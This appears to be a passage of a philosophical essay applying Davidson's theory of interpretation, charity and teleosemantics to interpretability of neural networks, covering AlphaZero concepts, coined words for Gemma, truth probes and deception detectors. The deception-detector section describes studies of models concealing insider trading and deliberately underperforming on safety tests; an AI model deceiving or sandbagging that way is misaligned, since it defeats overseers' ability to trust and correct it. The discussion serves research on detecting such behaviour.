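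Davidson says that if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same either, so he doesn't conclude that everybody shares one scheme. He allows that local differences exist. One language may have a simple predicate that matches nothing in another, and we can say so clearly because we can translate most of the rest. A network with a single category for horses and cows at night is consistent with his argument.

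Some critics reply that Davidson attacked the wrong idea. Wang (2009), in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, argues that a scheme is the framework that determines which sentences can be true or false, not a set of sentences that people hold true. In his example, a Chinese physician says that an excess of yin in a person's spleen makes it painful. According to Wang, a Western doctor wouldn't call this false, because she can't tell whether it asserts anything. The sentence has a truth-value in the physician's scheme but not in hers. If much of an alien scheme is like this, the scheme isn't "largely true" from our point of view, and Davidson's formula doesn't describe it.

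Davidson could answer that Wang explains the example in English. Wang's readers learn that traditional Chinese medicine traces disease to a lost balance between yin and yang, so they have some idea of what the physician means. Davidson makes the same point about the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who used English to explain how Hopi differs from it. But this reply is incomplete, because we may be able to learn a concept that we cannot translate. The Western doctor could study Chinese medicine for years and learn to use "yin" as its practitioners do without ever finding an equivalent in her own medicine.

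Wang's picture also suits neural networks better in one respect. Tarski's test applies only to sentences, and a feature is not a sentence. It is hard to see how the test would apply to a chess engine, which has ways of sorting positions but no language.

### Locating a representation without interpreting it

Pierucci and colleagues ask whether large language models use distinctions for which there is no adequate human concept. They define these "xeno-representations", from the Greek for "foreign", as everything a model represents and uses that we cannot adequately relate to human concepts. This definition leaves open whether any exist.

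Their proposal depends on separating designation from interpretation. Researchers can designate a representation by specifying how to find it, when it is active and what happens when they change it. To interpret it, they have to say what it stands for. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that is active on all of the following:

- a deceptive promise in a conversation
- a deceptive cadence in music, where the harmony seems about to end and goes somewhere else
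- a clause in a law that makes an exception, so that the rule has to be read differently
- a step near the end of a computer program that sends it to a different output
- a picture in which an object that first stands out turns out to belong to the background

"Violated expectation" is a fair description, but the model might be grouping these cases by something more specific. We could know exactly where the feature is and what it does without knowing what the model is grouping them by.

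Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking for structures that recur across contexts, that affect the output when researchers intervene on them, and that remain stable even though human labels for them are weak or keep changing. Recurrence and intervention are good tests of whether the model uses a feature. Unstable labels are much weaker evidence of an alien concept, because researchers could also struggle to label a feature that stands for something ordinary but often misfires, or one with several unrelated meanings. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a feature with a clear causal role may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation.

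They also give a mathematical argument that more distinctions are possible inside a model than human descriptions could cover. Let Z be the set of possible states of a layer, and count any subset of Z as a property. A description is a finite string of symbols, and we can put all finite strings in a numbered list, ordered by length and then alphabetically. But if Z is infinite, Cantor's theorem implies that no numbered list can include all its subsets. There are therefore more properties than descriptions, so some properties have no finite description.

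Real networks store their activations with limited precision, so Z is finite, and in principle we could describe any property by listing the states that have it. Pierucci and colleagues recognise this and say that the gap then concerns the length of descriptions. Ten neurons that can only be on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, which is more than 10³⁰⁸. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are fewer than 10¹⁴⁸ descriptions of up to 100 characters, so almost none of the properties has a description that short.

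The calculation is correct, but it only counts the possible ways of dividing up a system's states. It doesn't show which of them, if any, the system uses. The same calculation applies to ten light switches, and nobody thinks light switches have concepts beyond our grasp. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most of the subsets are arbitrary and that whether trained models contain xeno-representations is an empirical question.

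Another reason the argument doesn't help their search is that they are looking for representations that researchers can locate and manipulate, and anything a researcher can locate has a finite description, such as "states in which activity along this direction exceeds 2". The argument proves that some properties of an idealised network are indescribable, but it gives no reason to expect features that we can describe exactly and still not understand.

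Probes need labels supplied by people, and researchers often judge even unsupervised methods by whether people can label the results. So it isn't surprising that most features in the literature have familiar names. This removes one reason for thinking that networks have no features that match no human concept, but it isn't evidence that such features exist.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

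Chess is a good place to look for unfamiliar concepts, because people have studied the game for centuries and machines now play it much better than we do. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could still predict many human chess concepts from its internal activity. AlphaZero therefore shares many concepts with us, but it may or may not have others that we lack.

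Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such additions and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They began with positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered. They then looked for a direction *v* along which the chosen line always had at least as much activity as the worse one:

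v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activations at step t of the better line and the worse line. To keep the direction simple, they chose the one with the smallest total weight among those that satisfy this condition. Each direction is a candidate concept, and the positions that fit it serve as examples of the concept.

Many candidate concepts were familiar or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the example positions. It trained on some of the examples and was then tested on new ones. Students that trained on a concept's examples improved more than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the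 candidates. The second filter tested for novelty, keeping a concept only if its direction could be reconstructed more accurately from activity on AlphaZero's games than from activity on human games. It removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each saw puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept in each phase. They solved one set of puzzles without help, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

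| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, since with those counts the standard error across concepts should be at least 0.3. The gain would still be more than two standard errors above zero.

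It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. There was no control group for them, whereas some of the networks were trained on random positions for comparison. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have led the players to look for stranger moves. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, more boldly described AlphaZero's additional knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The grandmasters' results are evidence only about concepts that had already proved teachable to a network.

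In a puzzle illustrating one of the concepts, a grandmaster moved White's bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn move weakens the black king so much that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles for this concept to solving two of four.

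An onlooker might have thought AlphaZero's move was a mistake, since the bishop loses time and ends up on e3 anyway. But this explanation of why it works uses only ordinary chess terms. The grandmaster and AlphaZero agree about what bishops do and what counts as winning, and disagree about which move is stronger. We could therefore say that AlphaZero has either a new concept or a set of true beliefs about when familiar manoeuvres work. Schut and colleagues don't separate new knowledge from new ways of reasoning with old knowledge, and we shouldn't expect them to if Davidson is right that no clear line divides concepts from beliefs.

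### New words for a language model

Grandmasters can learn an idea from examples without anyone naming it, but in most other subjects we would want a word for it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that humans and machines have different concepts, and that we should coin words both for machine concepts we need to learn and for human concepts we want to teach machines.

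Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested a way of doing this on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. A language model takes in each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding. The researchers added a new word and trained only its embedding, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Each training example contained a question, a request for "a ___ answer" with the new word in the blank, and an answer of the desired kind. They used 2,100 examples for each of seven words, which stood for long answers, short answers, single-sentence answers, frequent use of the word "like", flattery, refusal and wrong answers.

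On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples. The word for single-sentence answers closed 98%, shortening answers from about 43 sentences to about 2. The word for long answers closed the least, at 36%.

They then asked Gemma what the new words meant, and tested its answers by substituting them for the words. A longer description, which another model compiled from Gemma's answers to twelve questions, closed 83% of the gap on average, while Gemma's best single-word synonym closed only 39%.

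One of Gemma's synonyms for the single-sentence word was "lack". When Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also shortened answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger model from the same company, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that seems unrelated to human readers but has the same effect on models. The models seem to use an English word in their own way, a little like the friend who says "yawl". But "a lack answer" isn't English, and a person asked for one might also guess that it should be short.

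Other synonyms probably reflect the experiment more than the model's concepts. For the word that increased the use of "like", Gemma suggested "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", which closed between 1% and 5% of the gap. That word's embedding began as a copy of the one for "single", so the model may have mislabeled its own representation by describing the starting point instead of what the word had come to do.

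A description can steer the model successfully and still be the wrong label. The description for the "wrong answer" word closed 127% of the gap, meaning it produced answers that scored as even more wrong than the training examples. But the description was an instruction to be unhelpful, or to reply with a random word or a random string of characters. Gibberish scores high for wrongness, but it is a different concept from a mistaken answer. The check only compares the effects of a word and a description on one measure, so it doesn't show that they mean the same thing.

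All seven concepts came from the researchers, so these tests show a machine learning human concepts, not people learning a machine's. An eighth concept comes closer to being a machine's own. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a word for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, and 28% of the time with only five examples in the prompt. People can state this concept exactly, but it is hard to see how they could apply it by reading an answer, which is almost the opposite of the grandmasters' position.

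### Does teaching a concept support Davidson?

The chess result supports Davidson's view of local differences in concepts. The grandmasters and AlphaZero shared the board, the rules, the aim of winning and many ordinary chess concepts, and with that background the grandmasters could apparently learn something new, as Davidson would expect. The result doesn't show that humans can learn every concept a machine might have, because the study selected concepts for teachability before any human saw them.

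Davidson's critics can accept the result too. The players learned from examples alone, and Schut and colleagues found it hard to say what the examples of a concept had in common. So the players may have extended their own scheme rather than translated AlphaZero's, much as a Western doctor might learn to use "yin". Davidson could reply that once the players have the new concept they can name it, and then their English contains a translation after all. This is reasonable, but it weakens his claim, because "translatable" now means translatable into some language we could learn to speak, and his critics need not deny that.

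Failure to teach a concept would be more informative if we had independent evidence that there was a concept to teach. Davidson's argument assumes that translation is our only evidence of this, which is plausible for a whole language. But for a feature in a chess engine, we can also test whether a second network can learn something from examples and use it to find strong moves in positions it has never seen. If it can, there is evidently something to learn, whether or not any human can learn it. A concept that passed this test repeatedly, while the best human players made no progress with it after long study, would be good evidence for the critics. It would still be a local difference in a system that otherwise shares our chess concepts.

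In the grandmaster study, the players did not improve on five concepts that had passed the network test. Each concept was tested on only one player, with about four puzzles before study and four after, so the lack of improvement could easily be chance.

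## Charity: assuming that the system is mostly right

Because we understand nearly everything else the friend says, we can ask whether he has made a mistake when he says "yawl." Davidson also wanted to know how an interpreter reaches that understanding. In what he called radical interpretation, the interpreter starts without knowing what any of the speaker's words mean or what she believes. The interpreter can observe which sentences she accepts as true and what is happening around her when she accepts them.

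The philosopher W. V. Quine, Davidson's mentor, imagined a speaker who says "Gavagai!" as a rabbit runs past. Suppose she says it twenty times, eighteen times in front of a rabbit and twice in front of a dog half hidden in long grass. The word could mean "rabbit", in which case she was right eighteen times. But it could also mean "wolf", if she believed each time that she was looking at a wolf. Nothing she has said rules this out because, as with "yawl", a different belief can compensate for a different meaning.

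The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes this as a problem of too many unknowns. The interpreter solves it by assuming that the speaker believes what he would believe in her place. If he would think there was a rabbit, he assumes that she does too, and provisionally translates "gavagai" as "rabbit". He rejects "wolf" because that translation would make her wrong every time.

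For Quine, this policy was a practical maxim. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, he thought that a translator has good practical reasons to prefer "rabbit" to "undetached rabbit part", but that no fact makes "rabbit" the correct translation. Davidson makes the stronger claim that interpretation requires charity, which "is not an option". Until we have matched the speaker's sentences with sentences of our own, we haven't attributed any beliefs to her that could be mistaken. An interpreter who refused to assume that she was mostly right would have only a record of the sounds she made.

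### Truth and coherence

Under the principle of charity, the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true, especially those about things in plain view, and mostly logically consistent. We need the second assumption because if we found no consistency in what someone said, we would have no reason to think that she was saying anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that this assumption is not a compliment or a guess about the speaker's intelligence.

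The two parts can conflict. Suppose that on one occasion with the dog, the speaker walks closer, hears it bark and takes back "gavagai". If the word means "rabbit or dog in long grass", her first statement was true and she has withdrawn it for no reason, since the dog is still in the grass. If it means "rabbit", she made a mistake and corrected it. The second interpretation gives her one more false belief but makes much better sense of what she did. Thorpe (2017), in *Radical interpretation, scepticism, and the possibility of shared error*, explains that coherence can overturn the interpreter's early conclusions in this way, one sentence at a time. It can't overturn most of them, because the interpretation would then have no basis.

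Assuming coherence does very little to narrow down the content of a single feature, since a feature doesn't assert or withdraw anything and has no negation. That leaves the assumption of truth, which on its own would have favoured translating the speaker's "gavagai" as "rabbit or dog in long grass".

An interpreter can recover some of the missing evidence by looking at several features together, but that evidence won't always favour the narrow label, "horse". Suppose the horse feature and a separate "cow" feature are both strongly active on the cow at night. The network then seems to represent one animal as two incompatible things if the first feature means "horse", but not if it means "horse or cow at night". One could also read the two activations as uncertainty about which animal it is.

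### Simplicity and explicable error

Davidson asks the interpreter to make the speaker right as far as possible, but also to keep the interpretation simple, allow for the effects of social conditioning, and use what we know from common sense and science about how people go wrong. He says the method can't eliminate disagreement and is meant only to supply enough agreement for a disagreement to be about something.

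Interpreters of features need these limits even more than interpreters of people do. Without them, an interpreter who follows charity will always choose a label under which the network never errs, which is the same bias that the automatic scores have. A preference for simple labels rules out a bare list of the activating inputs, but it gives a much weaker reason to reject "horse or cow at night".

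Asking whether an error can be explained helps more in deciding whether the feature represents horses or a wider category. If the network mistakes a cow in the dark for a horse because their outlines look similar, then brightening the photograph should reduce the feature's activity, and donkeys and deer in the dark should also activate it. If the feature stayed active on sharp infrared pictures of cows taken at night, with the horns and udder clearly visible, a wider category would be the better guess.

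Davidson's interpreter has eyes much like the speaker's, and knows from his own experience when they are unreliable. Researchers have no such familiarity with image classifiers, which can fail on pictures that look clear to us. An interpreter who recognized an error only when he could explain it would treat a network's strangest mistakes as differences of concept. That seems wrong, because a mistake can be real even if nobody knows what caused it.

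### Could the interpreter and the system share an error?

Davidson argued that nobody's beliefs could be mostly false, because an interpreter must find a speaker mostly right. The philosopher Barry Stroud objected that charity guarantees only that the speaker's beliefs match the interpreter's, and both could be wrong. Thorpe illustrates the objection with two brains in vats, wired together so that they have the same hallucination. Each could interpret the other as believing that it is sunny, and would think the other was right, even though there was no sunshine.

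Davidson once imagined an interpreter who knows everything about the world. Like any interpreter, it would have to find us mostly right, and since all of its own beliefs are true, ours would have to be mostly true as well. Critics answered that one could as easily imagine an interpreter whose beliefs are all false and prove, by the same reasoning, that everyone is mostly wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, Davidson came to regret the example.

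Thorpe thinks the objection misreads Davidson. On Thorpe's reading, charity requires the interpreter to match the speaker's sentences with the conditions that actually cause her to accept them, not to find beliefs that he shares. An interpreter in a vat, with false beliefs about what those conditions are, would be applying the method incorrectly. This seems to me a good but limited answer. Thorpe doesn't try to show that Davidson's account of meaning is true, and the answer gives an interpreter no way to check whether he is applying the method correctly.

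Shared error is an ordinary practical problem in interpretability. Suppose the people who tagged a network's training photographs marked mules as horses, and people with the same habit tagged the test photographs. The horse feature is active on mules, and this is scored as a success in every test. Thorpe's version of charity would require the interpreter to look at the animals themselves, and he would discover the mules. But then he would have to decide whether the network is wrong about mules or its feature means "horse or mule". Both animals activate the feature, so correcting the shared error brings back the disjunction problem.

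### Lewis and the facts about Karl

Davidson's interpreter works from behaviour. In 1974, the philosopher David Lewis replied to him with a version of the problem in which the interpreter has much more information. Chalmers (2025) quotes Lewis's description at length in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. We start out knowing everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, but nothing about what he believes, wants or means. From the physical facts, we have to "solve for the rest".

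Lewis kept a principle of charity, but his was about reasonableness more than truth. Roughly, we should take Karl to believe what we would have believed if we had lived his life and had his evidence. It can therefore be charitable to attribute a false belief to someone, as when the photograph is so dark that any sensible observer would take the cow for a horse. The principle is hard to apply to a network because we would have to say what we would have believed if our only evidence had been its training data.

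Lewis admitted that nobody could carry out his project on a real person, because nobody has enough information about a brain. Chalmers points out that we nearly have enough about an artificial network. He proposes working out a network's propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be, from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its environment. He calls this propositional interpretability. He uses "attitude" loosely enough to cover a thermostat's representation of the temperature, so the project doesn't depend on whether networks have minds.

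His reason for wanting attitudes is that a list of active concepts can leave out what matters most. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even with the whole proposition, we would need to know whether it was a goal, a belief or a supposition. Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", which would record entries such as these as a system plays chess:

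- Goal: I win this game.
- Judgment, with a probability of 0.8: if I move the queen to f8, I will win.
- Goal: I move the queen to f8.

Nobody can yet produce such a log. Sparse autoencoders are better at finding concepts than whole propositions, and published work hasn't shown that they identify goals or probabilities. A model's written reasoning does state whole propositions, but it often misdescribes the process that produced the answer.

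### What the internal facts add

An interpreter can learn more by looking inside a system, as a study that Chalmers discusses shows. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play Othello, then trained probes to read from its activity which squares held black or white tiles. We might not have been able to tell from the moves alone whether the network was keeping track of the board. The researchers also changed the activity so that a probe would indicate a white tile on e4 instead of a black one, and the network then made moves that suited the altered board. This experiment, which Davidson's interpreter couldn't have run, is good evidence of a state that works like a belief about e4.

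Other interventions have had less clear results. Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which suggests that the change went beyond a single sentence. But when researchers prompted it with "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". An interpreter could say that the model now has a false belief about the tower but fails to draw an obvious conclusion from it, or that the edit changed what the model associates with the words "Eiffel Tower" and it never had a belief about where the tower is. Charity's requirement of coherence favours the second description, though people also fail to draw obvious conclusions from their beliefs.

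Chalmers thinks we still need a theory of how physical or computational facts determine content. Most current candidates appeal to the information a state carries, to how the system uses that state, or to both, but no complete theory exists. We could know every weight and activation and still lack such a theory, just as we could know all of the horse feature's dispositions without knowing which of its responses were correct.

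Chalmers suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a language model probably has a false belief if it gives the same wrong answer however we ask the question, and may have no settled belief if its answer depends on the wording. This rule is sensible and close to how we treat people, but we can apply it only if we know what the model's words mean. A model that consistently used "arthritis" for a wider class of ailments would also consistently give answers that look wrong to us.

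### Training a probe for truth

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a language model believes what it writes. One approach is to train a probe on statements that people have marked true or false. From a layer's activations *h*, a simple probe calculates

probability of "true" = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training fits the weights *w* and the constant *b* to the human tags.

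The tags record what is true, or at least what the researchers think is true, but the developer wanted to know what the model believes. A tag misdescribes the model's belief exactly when the model is mistaken. Using the tags anyway means assuming that the model is mostly right, which is the same assumption that Davidson's interpreter makes about the speaker.

Suppose there are 1,000 statements and the model has a true belief about 900 of them. A perfect probe for belief would agree with the human tags 90% of the time. A probe that scored 95% would look better, but it couldn't be detecting belief alone, because it would contradict the model's beliefs on at least 50 statements. It might have picked up another sign of truth that the model contains but doesn't use.

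If the model's 100 false beliefs are scattered at random over many subjects, they act as noise in training, and a simple probe may still find the right direction. If they fall into a pattern, they act as a consistent set of wrong labels. For example, if the model shared a popular misconception about bats, every statement in the set on that subject would train the probe to treat as false what the model believes. Researchers can reduce the problem by using only facts that the model almost certainly knows, such as the capitals of large countries. But "true", "believed by the model" and "widely repeated on the internet" all apply to the same sentences in such a set, so the labels don't determine which of the three the probe learns.

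### Four conditions for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

One part of charity is accuracy, which means that the state should generally match the truth where we would expect the model to know it. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, tested probes for this. They collected true and false statements about subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements, trained a classifier on all but one subject, and tested it on the remaining one. On average, the classifier was right 71% to 83% of the time, depending on the language model, compared with 50% for guessing.

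That is well above chance, but *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2024) reports a serious failure. Probes of this kind that were trained on plain statements generalised poorly to statements containing "not". A probe that had learned to recognise truth should have classified these correctly too, since a statement is true exactly when its negation is false. This is evidence that the state does not meet the second condition, coherence, which is the other part of charity and requires the state to respect logical relations such as negation.

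Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offer an explanation in *Truth is Universal*. In their account, a statement's truth affects the activations along two directions. Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *s* be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out an average that doesn't depend on truth, the activations are roughly

h = t G + t s P

where G is a general truth direction and P is a direction whose effect reverses when the statement contains "not". A probe trained only on plain statements always sees *s* = 1, so it learns the combined direction G + P. Its score on a negated statement is then

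(G + P) · t (G − P) = t (|G|² − |P|²)

If P is longer than G, the score has the wrong sign, so the probe classifies true negated statements as false. If the two have similar lengths, the score is close to zero and the probe performs at about chance.

P seems to represent whether the city and the country belong together, whatever the sentence claims about them. The product *t s* is +1 for "Paris is in France", which is true and plain, and for "Paris is not in France", which is false and negated. It is −1 for "Paris is in Spain" and "Paris is not in Spain". On plain statements, this property always agrees with truth. The researchers had chosen training statements on which the two properties coincide, so the probe's failure needn't mean that the model was confused about negation. Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier on both kinds of statement to separate the directions, and reported about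 94% accuracy at telling true statements from false ones.

One might hope to avoid human tags altogether by relying on coherence. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method takes a statement and its negation, and looks for a direction that gives them probabilities *p* and *q* that add up to 1, with one of the two close to 0. It does so by minimising

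(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

Truth meets this condition, but so does any other property that holds of exactly one statement in each pair. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that arbitrary properties can satisfy it. In one of the paper's experiments, the prompts mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the text, and the method could end up predicting Alice's opinion instead of the right answer. Coherence alone is therefore no better than accuracy alone at fixing content.

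Uniformity requires the model to represent truth the same way across subjects. If one direction marked true statements about cities and another marked true statements about animals, we would have little reason to think that either was a general representation of what the model believes. This condition resembles Davidson's preference for simple interpretations, because it prevents a researcher from building a "truth" feature out of whichever direction works for each subject. It isn't charity, since a model could be uniformly wrong.

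Under the use condition, the state should affect what the model does in the way a belief would, as the altered tile on e4 affected the Othello network's moves. This condition isn't charity either, because a state could guide a model's answers while being false most of the time. Such a state would meet the use condition but fail the accuracy condition, and we might then have to decide whether the model has many false beliefs or we have misread the state. Together, the four conditions make a belief label much harder to justify, but they set no threshold for how much inaccuracy to accept before changing the label.

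### Deception detectors

A liar says something she believes to be false, and usually wants someone else to believe it. So a deception detector faces all the difficulties of attributing beliefs to a model, and must also identify the model's intentions.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and another used simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic behaviour, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on a safety test. When the threshold was set so that 1% of ordinary chat responses raised a false alarm, the probe detected 95% to 99% of the responses they had classed as deceptive. They still thought this was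 insufficient for a robust defence.

The figures depend on classifying the responses correctly. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers currently lack responses they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Applying such a label requires a claim about what the model believed and what it was trying to do.

Suppose a model tells a visitor that a museum opens at nine, when it opens to the public at ten. The model may know the right time and be lying to get the visitor to arrive early. It may be mistaken about the time. It may be playing an unreliable guide in a story that the visitor asked for. Or it may be using "opens" to mean when the staff unlock the building, which they do at nine. The sentence is the same in each case, so a researcher who labels it "deceptive" is assuming the first explanation.

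Careless labels would lead a developer to choose the wrong detector. Suppose a test set has 100 false statements, all labelled deceptive, of which 70 are lies, 20 are mistakes and 10 are made while playing a role. A perfect deception detector would flag the 70 lies and seem to have missed 30 cases, while a detector that responded to any false statement would catch all 100. The developer would choose the second, which would then raise an alarm whenever the model made an honest mistake or wrote a villain's false dialogue.

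Instructing a model to lie makes the labels more reliable, because the researcher knows the model was told to say something false. But a model that obeys the instruction isn't deceiving the person who gave it, and its internal activity may resemble acting more than deceit. Researchers can instead ask the same question in many neutral settings, treat a stable answer as the model's belief, and look for a setting where the model says something else to gain an advantage. This is better evidence, but the model's belief might have changed in the new setting, because prompts sway models much more easily than a change of company sways people. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider several workarounds and conclude that they are valuable but insufficient on their own.

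## Function: what a feature was trained to do and what the network does with it

People supply the labels in a deception test and the tags on training photographs, but biology seems to offer a standard of correctness that nobody has to assign. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping blood, which is why we say it has failed. If a feature has the function of being active when a horse is present, its activity in response to a cow at night is a failure in the same sense, however often it happens.

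Philosophers call theories of this kind teleosemantics, from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose. Their main task is to explain how something can acquire a function that nobody gave it.

### Selection, learning and stabilised success

The philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan explains function by natural selection. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive, which is part of why hearts exist today. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and the noise is a by-product. A thing can have a function that it rarely performs. Most sperm never reach an egg, but their function is still to fertilise one. This is an advantage over accounts based on correlation, which could count a mismatch as a mistake only if it was rare.

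Millikan works out what a signal means by looking at whatever uses it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the slap means danger even if most slaps are false alarms. In a network, the later layers use the feature. If during training they used its activity to produce the tag "horse", and this reduced the network's errors because the pictures showed horses, the feature stands for horses.

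Dretske's version relies on learning within a single life. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that, for Dretske, a state can't carry the information that there is a horse unless there is one. To allow for error, he adds a function. Suppose a jay eats a monarch butterfly, gets sick, and learns to avoid similar-looking butterflies. A state in its brain now controls this behaviour because it indicated monarchs, and so acquires the function of indicating them. When the same state makes the jay avoid a viceroy, a different butterfly with similar markings, it fails to perform that function.

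In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) objects that Dretske's account assumes a system already organised in the right way to acquire such functions. This objection seems less serious for a network, because engineers supply an architecture in which each layer affects the next, and neither the architecture nor the training rule depends on anything representing horses. But Wu also requires the system's own organisation to register the failure, and a tag supplied by a human doesn't obviously meet that requirement.

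Nicholas Shea's theory covers both evolution and learning. According to Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, it starts from a task function, a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. A component represents a property if it carries information about that property and carrying this information helps explain how the system performs the task. Misrepresentation explains some of the system's failures. An image classifier's task might be to tag animals correctly, and the horse feature's activity on the cow would then explain the wrong tag.

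People who accept teleosemantics can still disagree about whether the feature misrepresents the cow. Harding notes that followers of the philosopher Karen Neander usually deny that an unfavorable environment causes misrepresentation. If the earlier layers worked normally and darkness hid everything except a horse-like outline, they might say that the feature did what it was supposed to do.

### What gradient descent selects

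Networks learn by gradient descent. For each training example, a formula called the loss measures how bad the network's answer is, and the procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. For a weight *w* that feeds into a feature with activity *a*, the adjustment is

change in w = −η × (∂L/∂a) × (∂a/∂w)

Here η is a small step size. The next factor is how much the loss *L* would change if the feature were slightly more active on this example, and the last is how much the weight affects that activity. If more activity would have improved the answer, the adjustment makes the feature more active on similar examples.

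All three theories can therefore be applied to a feature. Millikan would ask which of its effects led training to preserve it. Dretske would ask what the feature indicated when training gave it influence over the output. Shea would ask which task the network's training stabilised, and which information explains the network's success at that task.

However, the loss measures the performance of the whole network. What training does to one feature depends on what the others are doing. Suppose a network calculates

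probability of a horse = σ(a − b)

where *a* is the activity of the horse feature, *b* is the activity of a feature for horns, and σ turns the difference into a probability, as it did in the truth probe. On a cow at night, *a* is 6. If the horns feature is inactive, the network gives a 99.8% probability of a horse, and training pushes the horse feature down hard. If *b* is 12, the probability is only 0.2%, and the push is about 400 times weaker. Training might then leave the horse feature active on cows at night indefinitely.

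We could say that the horse feature keeps failing and the horns feature corrects for it, or that the horse feature's function, in a network that also has the horns feature, is to respond to horses and cows at night. The loss is the same under either description, because the network's answer is right in both cases.

The problem is worse if no cow at night occurred in training, because no example pushed the feature towards or away from such cows. Training therefore did not select "horse" over "horse or cow at night". Millikan could reply that the feature helped because of the horses in the photographs, so cows play no part in explaining why training preserved it. That is a good reason to leave cows out of the label. But every horse in the photographs also had a horse-shaped outline, and an explanation in terms of outlines seems just as good. On that explanation, the feature was right about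 the cow, which had the outline too.

Biologists and philosophers have met the same difficulty with frogs, which snap at almost any small, dark, moving thing. In places where nearly all such things were flies, selection for catching flies favoured the same frogs as selection for catching small, dark, moving things.

Training data can still provide evidence of whether a feature's activity is an error. If the data included 80 cows at night tagged "cow", and training on them reduced the feature's activity, its remaining activity on such cows looks like a failure. If the taggers had marked them "horse", training would have encouraged that activity. An interpreter who has the data should therefore check what the network was rewarded for, as well as what activates the feature now.

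The reward used to train a language model may have little to do with truth. The first stage of training rewards only the prediction of existing text, so the model can be rewarded for predicting "the earth is flat", for example in a flat-earth newsletter. A feature that helped with this prediction might represent what the writer is about to claim rather than the shape of the earth.

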